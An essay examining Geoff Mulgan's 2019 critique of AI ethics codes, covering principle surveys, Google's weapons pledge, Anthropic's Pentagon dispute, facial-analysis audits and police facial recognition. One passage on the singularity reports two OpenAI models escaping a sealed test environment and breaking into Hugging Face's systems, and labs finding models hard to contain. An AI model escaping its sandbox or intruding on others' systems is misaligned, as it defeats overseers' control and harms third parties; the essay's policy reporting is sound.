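# Geoff Mulgan's critique of AI ethics principles and codes

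## The 2019 essay and the ethics codes it criticised

Geoff Mulgan's *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)* is a short essay about the lists of ethical principles for artificial intelligence that companies, governments and campaign groups were then publishing. Nesta, the British innovation foundation that Mulgan ran, posted it on its website on 16 September 2019. He feared that much of this activity would achieve little, and suggested five ways to reshape the field.

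Mulgan came to AI ethics mainly from government. According to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, he held posts in the UK government from 1997 to 2004, including director of the Strategy Unit and head of policy in Tony Blair's office. He then led the Young Foundation, a centre for social innovation, moved to Nesta in 2011, and became a professor at University College London in February 2020. Nesta had started in 1998 with a £250 million endowment from the National Lottery, and used the income to support new ventures, research and experiments in public services.

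### What the codes contained

A code of AI ethics is a published list of principles or rules that an organisation adopts for its own AI work or recommends to others. The principles are general values that an AI system or its maker should respect, such as fairness, privacy or transparency. Some codes fill a single page, while *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, has 290 pages.

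Mulgan based his account of the field on two surveys. For the first, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), all at ETH Zurich, searched for AI ethics codes and found 84, of which 88% had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third, and the set included none from individual African or South American countries. The researchers sorted the documents' contents under eleven headings.

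| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the documents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, even investments |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Cleaning bias out of data, respecting diversity, or giving people a right to appeal |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether harm chiefly means discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury |
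| Responsibility | 60 | Who answers for a system: developers, designers, institutions or the industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Technical safeguards, more research, or regulation |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Whether customers, society or all of humanity should benefit |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Freedom to flourish, or freedom from surveillance and manipulation |
| Trust | 28 | Whether to build public trust or to warn against too much of it |
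| Sustainability | 14 | Protecting the environment, or making societies fairer |
| Dignity | 13 | No document defined it |
| Solidarity | 6 | Mostly about jobs and the social safety net |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues describe as convergence. The more important finding, in the third column, is that organisations used the same words to mean different things. These differences followed their interests to some extent. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to ask for audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The counts also overstate the agreement, because the researchers filed non-bias, accessibility and redress all under "justice and fairness", so two codes could both be counted there without sharing a single demand.

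The other survey Mulgan used came from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Its staff first assessed the codes in their *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* in 2019. They found that almost all were voluntary commitments and that only three or four had any sign of oversight or enforcement. Most codes gave assurances, such as that a company would make sure its datasets were unbiased, but few examples of how to do it. Haas and Gießler (2020) repeated the assessment that April for *In the realm of paper tigers*, and found that ten of more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms.

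AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) counted only ten binding texts out of 160 partly because it excluded legislation, on the ground that laws bind by definition. But ten is still very few, because its test for "binding" was generous. A company could qualify by having an ombudsperson with the power to question its decisions, even without the power to reverse them. AlgorithmWatch still thought codes had some influence. Companies now discussed algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduced a system, and a published promise gives employees and campaigners something to hold a company to. New codes continued to appear, and Corrêa (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, summarised a review of 200.

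### The five claims

Mulgan first objects that people who write lists of principles tend to assume readers can deduce from them what to do in a particular case. He thinks ethical judgement mostly works by interpreting the case, and one reason he gives is that principles such as autonomy, justice and transparency often conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of developers who need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias from a system, but who must also give individuals more control over the same data to respect their privacy and autonomy. A hospital can't deduce from those two demands how many patient records it may use.

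His evidence is Nesta's work with members of the public. He reports that groups who spent time on real questions about data and AI in health soon stopped treating AI and privacy as a choice between two options and reached conditional judgements. He calls such a judgement an ethical string, meaning that a use is acceptable under stated constraints, with named oversight and a trigger for reconsidering it. He also makes what he calls a guess, that the same method would narrow the gap between Western codes and critics in China and elsewhere who find the codes at odds with Confucian, Hindu or Islamic values. He cites no study for either point.

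Mulgan also appeals to medical ethics, but its history only partly supports him. The best-known approach in that field, principlism, specifies and balances a few general principles case by case. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, confirms that clinicians rarely invoke the high-level principles directly and rely more on precedents and their institutions' policies. But they still do this in the language of the principles, which medicine kept and built a practice around.

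Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, defend the lists of principles more directly. They compare principles to a constitution, which provides a foundation and shouldn't be faulted for offering no practical help with regulating medical appliances. Mulgan, by contrast, ended his essay by arguing that ethics should build up like case law. The two positions are closer than they look, since courts routinely decide cases under constitutions, but in 2019 AI had nobody to decide the cases.

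Mulgan's second claim is that too many people were discussing interesting but irrelevant questions about the future. One example is the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves too fast for humans to follow or direct. Another is the "trolley problem" for driverless cars, in which the software must choose between killing its owner and killing a pedestrian. He says no designers were really working with such choices. Meanwhile, algorithms were helping to decide medical treatment, probation and mortgages with little scrutiny. He would have preferred clever people to ask who should oversee facial recognition, or what regulators should do about targeted advertising on social media if it feeds compulsive behaviour.

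Third, he holds that ethics is often unavoidably political. He says professional AI ethicists had achieved "not much", in some cases because big companies had already co-opted them. He credits others with the real changes. Journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns; activists opposed autonomous weapons; officials wrote the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law; and academics documented particular abuses. He praises Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert who advised Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company with plans for a district of Toronto. She resigned in 2018 because she thought she would have more influence outside, and he knew of no ethics adviser to Facebook who had done the same.

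Mulgan offers a list of examples rather than a comparison, and one of them, the GDPR, works against his argument. Its substantive rules begin with general principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and it adds duties, regulators and fines. Its success therefore counts against relying on principles alone, but doesn't show that principles are useless.

Mulgan's fourth claim is that the field should be more critical of itself, and that the first test of a code is whether anyone can apply it. If nobody can, the code is only signalling. He thinks many codes fail this test when developers train a system on unstructured data, because it is hard or impossible to reveal the training data, identify bias, protect privacy or comply with the GDPR. These tasks are harder still for search engines, which change constantly with live data. The difficulty is real, but the test is too strict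 as stated, because a rule that people can follow only in part may still change a good deal of what they do. By Mulgan's own account, the GDPR had a serious effect on conduct even though some AI developers could hardly comply with it.

Mulgan's last claim is that ethics should connect to outcomes. He worries that the "sudden bubble" of spending on AI ethics was drawing money and effort away from working out how AI, combined with human intelligence, could improve health, education, the environment or the economy. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether this happened. His historical argument is stronger. Societies learned to live with the car through driving tests, speed limits, emission rules and drink-drive laws, and nobody derived any of these from an abstract code, although each had an ethical side. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York,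 he added speed bumps and campaigns against idling engines outside schools to the list, which included both laws and norms.

Nearly all of the examples in the 2019 essay are rules backed by penalties. Mulgan does not point this out, never discusses enforcement, and says little about institutions. A note at the end refers readers to his separate writing on regulation, including his 2016 proposal for a Machine Intelligence Commission.

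Mulgan finds nothing wrong with any of the codes, some of which his Nesta colleagues had written, and calls them all sensible and reasonable. He allows that the rush of principles "may have been a necessary phase". Morley and colleagues later overstated this concession, omitting his "may" and citing him for the view that the phase was important and necessary. Mulgan ends by saying that his arguments are not a reason to abandon AI ethics, which he expects to matter more over time.

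### Other critics in 2019

Several people reached similar conclusions that year. Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, found four differences between AI and medicine, where principles had worked tolerably well. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty, whereas AI developers answer first to their employers and shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history that taught doctors what good conduct is. It has tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing, and it can discipline those who break the rules. AI development had none of this to a comparable degree, so agreement on words like "fairness" hid political disagreements that would emerge only when someone tried to build something. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’* announced a report,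 written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, that concentrated on conflicts between values. It named four: accuracy against equal treatment, personalisation against solidarity, better services against privacy, and convenience against self-actualisation and dignity. Stephen Cave, the centre's director, said that vague principles were postponing the ethical debate and might distract from regulation.

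Mulgan's complaints about vagueness and conflict are therefore not original to him, and Mittelstadt argues them with more care. Mulgan's essay differs in proposing the conditional permission, which he wants ordinary members of the public to help write. He also sees that public outcry had produced much of the progress so far. Mittelstadt thinks it unacceptable that people should have to depend on such outcry, or on a company's fear for its reputation, to protect their vital interests. Both can be right, but Mittelstadt's view suggests building a profession with enforceable duties, while Mulgan's suggests starting by learning from campaigners.

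### The singularity remark after seven years

The essay's dismissal of the singularity has aged worse than anything else in it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, think he is wrong. But they also recount an incident OpenAI had disclosed a few days before, in which two of its models escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even people who reject Altman's description have to decide what to do about the break-in.

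By then, governments and AI laboratories were treating loss of control as a current problem. In September 2026, Axios reported that the US and China would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, it reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release, and that both companies had found such models hard to contain in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. In a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, a former British Defence Secretary compared the threat from superintelligent AI to nuclear war and argued for prohibition.

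The other critics of 2019 have also shifted their focus. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, discuss the existential warnings AI companies give about their own products, and argue that the public should demand more from the companies than promises of growth. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, asks what kind of society people should want from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks.

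In Mulgan's defence, he was writing about how to divide attention in 2019, and the decisions on probation and mortgages were real. His argument still has serious supporters. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but object that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing. Mulgan's rule that ethicists should work on live dilemmas also still holds, in a sense, because loss of control is now a live dilemma.

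The rule gives no warning of problems that take years of work before anyone can do much about them, so a field that waits until they arise will start late. In 2019 it would have been fair to say that the singularity was not yet relevant, but calling it irrelevant was a forecast, and it was wrong within seven years.

He has not defended the word since, and his later writing suggests that his view of the technology has changed. In *AI, AGI and the future*, Mulgan writes that people will have to make sense of "life with super-intelligent machines", and he doubts that familiar questions, such as whether a machine is conscious or should have rights, will be enough. He expects something closer to an ecosystem than to a single super machine, with predators and diseases as well as harmony. He and several co-authors had already proposed a body to track and predict AI's effects in *The Case for a Global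 AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, which would give future questions the kind of organised attention he had little patience for in the 2019 essay.

Mulgan still suspects that talk about AI risk can be a distraction. In the Carnegie Council interview, recorded in late 2023, he criticised the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for talking as if safety were the only issue that mattered in AI. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) goes further and describes a deliberate strategy in which technology companies pay for university ethics centres and for work on the safety of their models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. This draws away people who might otherwise be writing enforceable rules. In 2019 he complained that the distant risks were irrelevant, whereas he now argues that companies talk about large risks to avoid being governed, which could be true even if the risks are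 not small.

This claim is also harder to prove, because it concerns motives, and it is hard to reconcile with his own 2023 proposal, in which he and his co-authors presented shared knowledge about AI as necessary for more serious regulation later. Testing the strongest models is one way to get that knowledge. In *The AI distraction playbook*, a slightly longer version of the same piece, Mulgan (2026) does call the testing at Britain's AI Security Institute important, but objects that it covers only a tiny part of the problem.

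## Whether codes change conduct: developers, public services and Google's AI Principles

Mulgan gave few worked examples for his claim that a code nobody can apply is only signalling. His colleague Eddie Copeland, Nesta's director of government innovation, had given three earlier in 2019, in Nesta's *Does the public sector really need a code of AI ethics?* Copeland thought nearly all codes failed in one of two ways. Broad ones, such as Google's, offered almost no guidance in specific cases, and detailed ones made demands that became impractical as the AI became more complex.

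### Three levels of complexity

Copeland's simplest example (Level 1) is a model of fire risk. Firefighters list what makes a building dangerous, officials find data on those factors, and machine learning is used once to set the weight of each. At Level 2 the software also chooses the factors. A council might run it over thousands of free-text case notes about vulnerable children to predict which children are likely to go into care. At Level 3 both the data and the model keep changing, as in a police system that constantly analyses video and sound from dozens of train stations for suspicious behaviour.

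| Common demand | Fire risk (Level 1) | Children's case notes (Level 2) | Live station CCTV (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be open about the training data | Possible | Possible in principle, because the notes are finite | Much harder, because new data keeps arriving |
| Find bias in the data | Manageable with a few structured datasets | Extremely hard, and the model may infer race or religion from other details | Partial at best, using samples and summary statistics |
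| Open the code and explain how it works | Manageable, because people chose the factors | Often uninformative, because there may be no single point of decision | The same, and the model keeps changing |
| Explain results and hold someone accountable | Manageable | Very hard if nobody understands the model | Very hard for the same reason |

The first row has a problem that Copeland doesn't mention. A council can't publish children's case notes, even if they are finite, so it could only describe them. Similarly, since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish only a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, which a company can list even if it trained on much of the web. Readers can't tell from such a coarse summary whether a model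 treats some group unfairly, and the requirement doesn't cover single-purpose systems like Copeland's three.

A requirement can be workable even if some systems fail it. Copeland himself concludes that complex, changing algorithms are unsuitable for child protection, because staff there need explanations that such systems can't give. In that case, requiring an explanation works as intended, because it gives the council a reason not to use the model. His main objection is to a hard rule for every context, which would also keep an unexplainable system out of waste collection, where it might do no harm. That is a good reason to vary the rule with the risk, but it doesn't make the rule mere signalling.

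### Questions instead of a code

Copeland had himself drafted a code of ten principles, which Trendall (2018) reported that February in *Nesta proposes public sector code of conduct for AI decision making*. One principle asked public bodies to publish details of their training data even for systems that learn continuously, the demand that Copeland later found so difficult at Level 3.

Some readers thought the draft too weak, while others compared it to making someone walk in front of the first cars with a red flag. Copeland accepted the comparison but defended the flag as a temporary precaution, which gave way to better rules once people trusted cars. He nevertheless turned the principles into questions, in Nesta's *20 questions for public sector use of algorithmic decision making*. They covered an algorithm's purpose, intended outcomes, workings and biases, what an organisation would do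 about the biases, and who would be accountable. Copeland thought an organisation that couldn't answer any one of them well enough should not use the algorithm on real cases. He soon decided that 20 questions were too many to be useful and cut them to a minimum set, in Nesta's *10 questions to answer before using AI*.

By early 2019 Copeland wanted to "ditch the codes" and trust the professional judgement of public servants. They would still have to answer the ten questions when challenged, but if the system was too complex for a full answer, they would decide whether that was reason enough to stop. After a workshop with European cities in Helsinki that April, he concluded that this was not enough. In Nesta's *What would it take to help cities innovate responsibly with AI?* he added a method that starts from the desired outcome and tests several solutions (some of which may not need AI),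 a more representative mix of people on each project, and training.

Both men prefer judging cases to deducing answers from principles, but Copeland leaves the judgement to public servants, whereas Mulgan wanted to involve members of the public. Copeland relies heavily on the damage a mistake would do to an organisation's reputation, and writes that "one would hope" this is incentive enough. This seems optimistic, since a mistake damages an organisation's reputation only if people find out about it.

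Lists of questions can also become mere paperwork. Morley and colleagues reviewed tools for turning principles into practice and found that developers often treat them as a one-off test to complete and forget. Developers can also choose the tool whose definition of fairness or explanation suits them best.

British guidance later moved partway towards Copeland. The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* says existing guidance can be "lengthy, complex and sometimes overly abstract", but the government still has a general code for public servants, the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* gives English councils questions to ask when they buy AI, and ties them to data protection law and the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect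 equality. The link to the law fixes the main weakness in Copeland's version, because a council without good answers may be breaking the law.

### What developers do after reading a code

A code that people can apply may still leave their decisions unchanged. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, affected the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered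 11 dilemmas, mostly adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. Critics of AI ethics have relied heavily on this result. Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), summarises it as showing that codes have almost no effect and don't change professionals' behaviour. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it among several studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't affect decisions.

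The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion. It measured what participants said they would do after a brief reading, and they could not propose a third option. The control group had also just read that ethics was the backbone of the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics.

The groups were also small. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not see it. This difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, though they acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results. They also cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of the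 two that found no effect.

The most interesting result was a side finding about a dilemma that resembled Dieselgate, the scandal over Volkswagen software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Twelve students and 42 professionals said they would write such software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would, and the difference from the other students was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, so the result doesn't show that knowing about Dieselgate changed their answers. But it is the kind of effect Mulgan would expect journalism and real cases to have.

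Other research suggests that developers respond to requirements. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, had developers use RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility in their projects even though they had no choice about using it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study that shares part of its title with the IEEE code, found that developers considered ethics important in principle but remote from their current work. Regulation, however, forced them to consider ethical issues and made them more aware of those issues.

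Developers now also write instructions for AI coding agents. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, searched 40,079 files of such instructions from 8,893 software projects and closely read a sample of 702 ethics-related passages. These passages turned principles into concrete rules, roughly as critics of abstract codes had asked. However, the rules mainly concerned a project's developers, maintainers and communities, while public codes aim to protect users and society. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow these rules.

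### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles included a rule that was fairly easy to apply, so their history instead tests whether a company keeps a clear promise when doing so becomes difficult. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project. Kelleher's (2018) *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* reports that dozens resigned in May. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and published its principles days later, on 7 June.

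Google's *AI Principles* set general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Greene (2018), the head of Google's cloud business, told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that this meant turning down certain types of government contracts. But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

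Staff had forced Google out of Maven before the code existed, which supports Mulgan's critique. But the code seems to have mattered afterwards. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles were only part of the reason.

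On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council of eight people to consider questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, but scrapped it nine days later. One member, the Carnegie Mellon professor Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on 30 March. On 1 April thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments on transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that outside advocates also criticised her.

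On 4 April, Google added a note to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying it was ending the council because it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment". A critic quoted in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* wanted Google to follow up with binding commitments and external oversight. The council was only advisory, so it would not have provided either, even with less divisive members.

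In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. That July the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

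A contract for classified work followed in April 2026. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where appropriate human oversight and control are missing. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind that October, told the BBC that Google appeared unable to veto how the Pentagon used its AI.

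Other staff had already left. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had drafted red lines and an oversight process for government contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed his proposal. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody at Google evaluated it before the company signed.

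The weapons pledge passed Mulgan's test, because Google could apply it and probably did for several years. It failed because Google, which wrote it, could also delete it. The later wording comes closer to what Mulgan meant by signalling. Google now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and its spokesperson told the BBC that it follows its principles when it reviews military contracts. Turner records Hassabis insisting after the deal that the principles "haven't changed". Their wording is so broad that outsiders would find it hard to show that a contract breaks them.

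### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, by contrast, sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

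The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

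This is a strong counterexample to the idea that company limits are only for show, since Anthropic kept two of them at considerable cost. Anthropic was not refusing military work in general. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that records The Intercept sued to obtain show close cooperation between the military and all four companies chosen in 2025. The Pentagon also still had other AI suppliers. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists Google among eight companies in the agreements for classified networks that the department announced on 1 May. One supplier's limits restrain only that supplier, so a general ban on either use would have to come from law.

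### Exposure by outside researchers

Mulgan's claim about who changes AI practice has better support in facial analysis. In an audit called *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament from several countries, chosen to give a better balance of sex and skin colour than existing datasets. WGBH News (2018) reported accuracy of about 99% for light-skinned men, but IBM's software misclassified close to 35% of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

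Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and errors fell most for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier. There are no earlier figures for those two, so nobody can say how much they had improved, and the comparison doesn't prove that the publicity caused the change. But the timing makes it likely, as does the fact that IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their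 updates.

The improvement was narrow. A US government study in 2019 tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM built a more diverse dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to that use, so it reduced one harm but violated those users' privacy.

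Mulgan credited academics who documented abuses, so this case fits his claim, but it also shows how much the claim depends on labels. Buolamwini was a researcher who founded a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, and many people would call her an AI ethicist. If ethicists who succeed are counted as academics or activists, the profession will always look ineffective. The methods are easier to compare. Buolamwini and Raji published a number for each named product, which a competitor could beat and a customer could check, and codes rarely contain similar figures.

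### Codes as standards to invoke

The best defence of codes holds even if reading one changes nobody's mind. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argues that their main value lies in influencing the culture of AI developers. Björn Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) is another defence. On this view, which AlgorithmWatch partly shares, a code can give staff and critics an agreed standard to invoke.

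Google's staff have used its principles in this way. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts with the US and Israel. She told the BBC that the company's direction had made her lose faith in its commitment to its professed values. The deleted pledge was also useful because Google had to remove it in public, which alerted critics more than a year before the classified contract.

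Yet the staff won in 2018, when Google had no published principles, and lost in 2026, when it did. The comparison is imperfect because the company was under different pressures by then and its principles no longer prohibited weapons. Still, it suggests that leverage over the company matters more than a standard to invoke.

Staff also need to be able to speak out. A University of Oxford project on codes for AI argues that a code can be useless without institutional support, such as protection for whistleblowers, and can even make people complacent. It gives the example of Enron, an energy company that had an inspiring code of ethics but collapsed through massive mismanagement. Liguori defied restrictions in her contract to talk to the BBC, and said that in principle she is not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

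## Conditions instead of principles: public deliberation and live facial recognition

Mulgan's main alternative to a code starts with a specific decision, such as whether a hospital may give patients' scans to a company that trains AI on them. Members of the public learn about the case, argue about it and agree on conditions. Mulgan writes the resulting ethical string as a formula, with x for the use, y for the constraints, z for the overseer and q for the trigger. The string would add to the principle of privacy by specifying what the hospital may do, who will check and when it must ask again.

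The trigger, the most unusual part, requires people who accept a use now to say what would change their minds. Mulgan includes it because he thinks the right answers will probably change with experience.

He compares this way of building up ethics to case law. In a common-law country, judges decide one dispute at a time and publish their reasons. Later judges follow the decision if the relevant facts are alike, and explain the difference if they aren't. A constitution, by contrast, sets out general powers and rights before disputes arise. If ethics worked like case law, a council that wanted cameras in its library could look up what an earlier group had decided about cameras in a station, and ask whether a library is different.

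But precedents have force because lower courts must follow higher ones and the losing side must comply. A citizens' panel in Leeds doesn't bind one in Bristol, let alone a police force. Mulgan's essay doesn't explain how strings would gain such authority.

### A string for live facial recognition

In 2019, Mulgan wanted people to work on questions such as police use of live facial recognition, which is a good test case. A camera films people in a public place, software compares each face with a police watchlist, and an officer reviews any match. South Wales Police began trialling the technology in 2017. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, challenged its use in court. He lost on 4 September 2019, twelve days before Mulgan's essay appeared.

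In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed part of that decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, and Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The force had used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces, although its watchlists held only 400 to 800 people. The judges still considered the use proportionate, because the benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges was minor. They objected that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category, people "where intelligence is required", could cover anyone who interested the police. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

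Police already had a government code of practice for surveillance cameras, in place since 2013, which contained 12 guiding principles and required any use of facial recognition to be clearly justified and proportionate. The Court of Appeal found that neither this code nor later guidance on facial recognition settled who could go on a watchlist or where police could deploy the cameras. This is a strong example for Mulgan's critique, because the principles were sensible and Parliament had approved them, but they left the two most important decisions open.

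Members of the public also attached conditions to police use of facial recognition. YouGov surveyed 4,109 adults for *Beyond face value* (2019), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. In the survey, 71% thought police should be able to use facial recognition in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime", and 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances. But only 49% supported it in day-to-day policing, even with appropriate safeguards, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*.

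The government announced its own conditions on 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It plans a specific law, a statutory code of practice, independent tests for bias and a new watchdog. The table combines these sources into one string, for illustration only. Neither Mulgan nor any of these bodies has written or endorsed it.

| Part | Illustrative wording | Source |
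|---|---|---|
| x (use) | Police may scan faces in a public place and compare them with a watchlist | Current practice in England and Wales |
| y (who) | The watchlist contains only defined groups, such as people wanted on a warrant | Bridges judgment |
| y (where) | Police have reason to believe that people on the watchlist will be there | Bridges judgment; the planned law has a looser version |
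| y (data) | The software deletes every face without a match almost instantly | Bridges judgment |
| y (errors) | Independent testers check for bias, and a person reviews each match before anyone acts on it | Planned law; 2013 code |
| z (oversight) | An independent watchdog can ask a court to stop a force | Planned law |
| q (trigger) | The permission lapses if crime doesn't fall by an amount fixed in advance | No official source; adapted from the 2019 survey |

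### What the string settles and what it leaves open

The principle "respect privacy" doesn't determine any of the constraints in the table. The two courts that heard the Bridges case applied the same right to private life, but only one found that the police had acted lawfully. An officer would know from the string of conditions that police can't add a protester to the watchlist merely because they find him interesting, and can't keep facial data from passers-by.

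The exact wording of each constraint still matters. The judges expected police to choose a place because they had reason to believe that people on the watchlist would be there. The Home Office would require only a belief that wanted people "could be present", a condition that central London would meet on almost any day.

The government's plan has no real equivalent of q, Mulgan's trigger for reopening the permission itself. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, but this only enforces the constraints. Mulgan's trigger would apply even if every force had followed the rules, because the benefits had failed to appear or the harm was worse than people expected.

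London's Metropolitan Police trialled fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. It gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so these figures can't show whether the cameras reduced crime, which was the condition on which 71% of people accepted their use in 2019.

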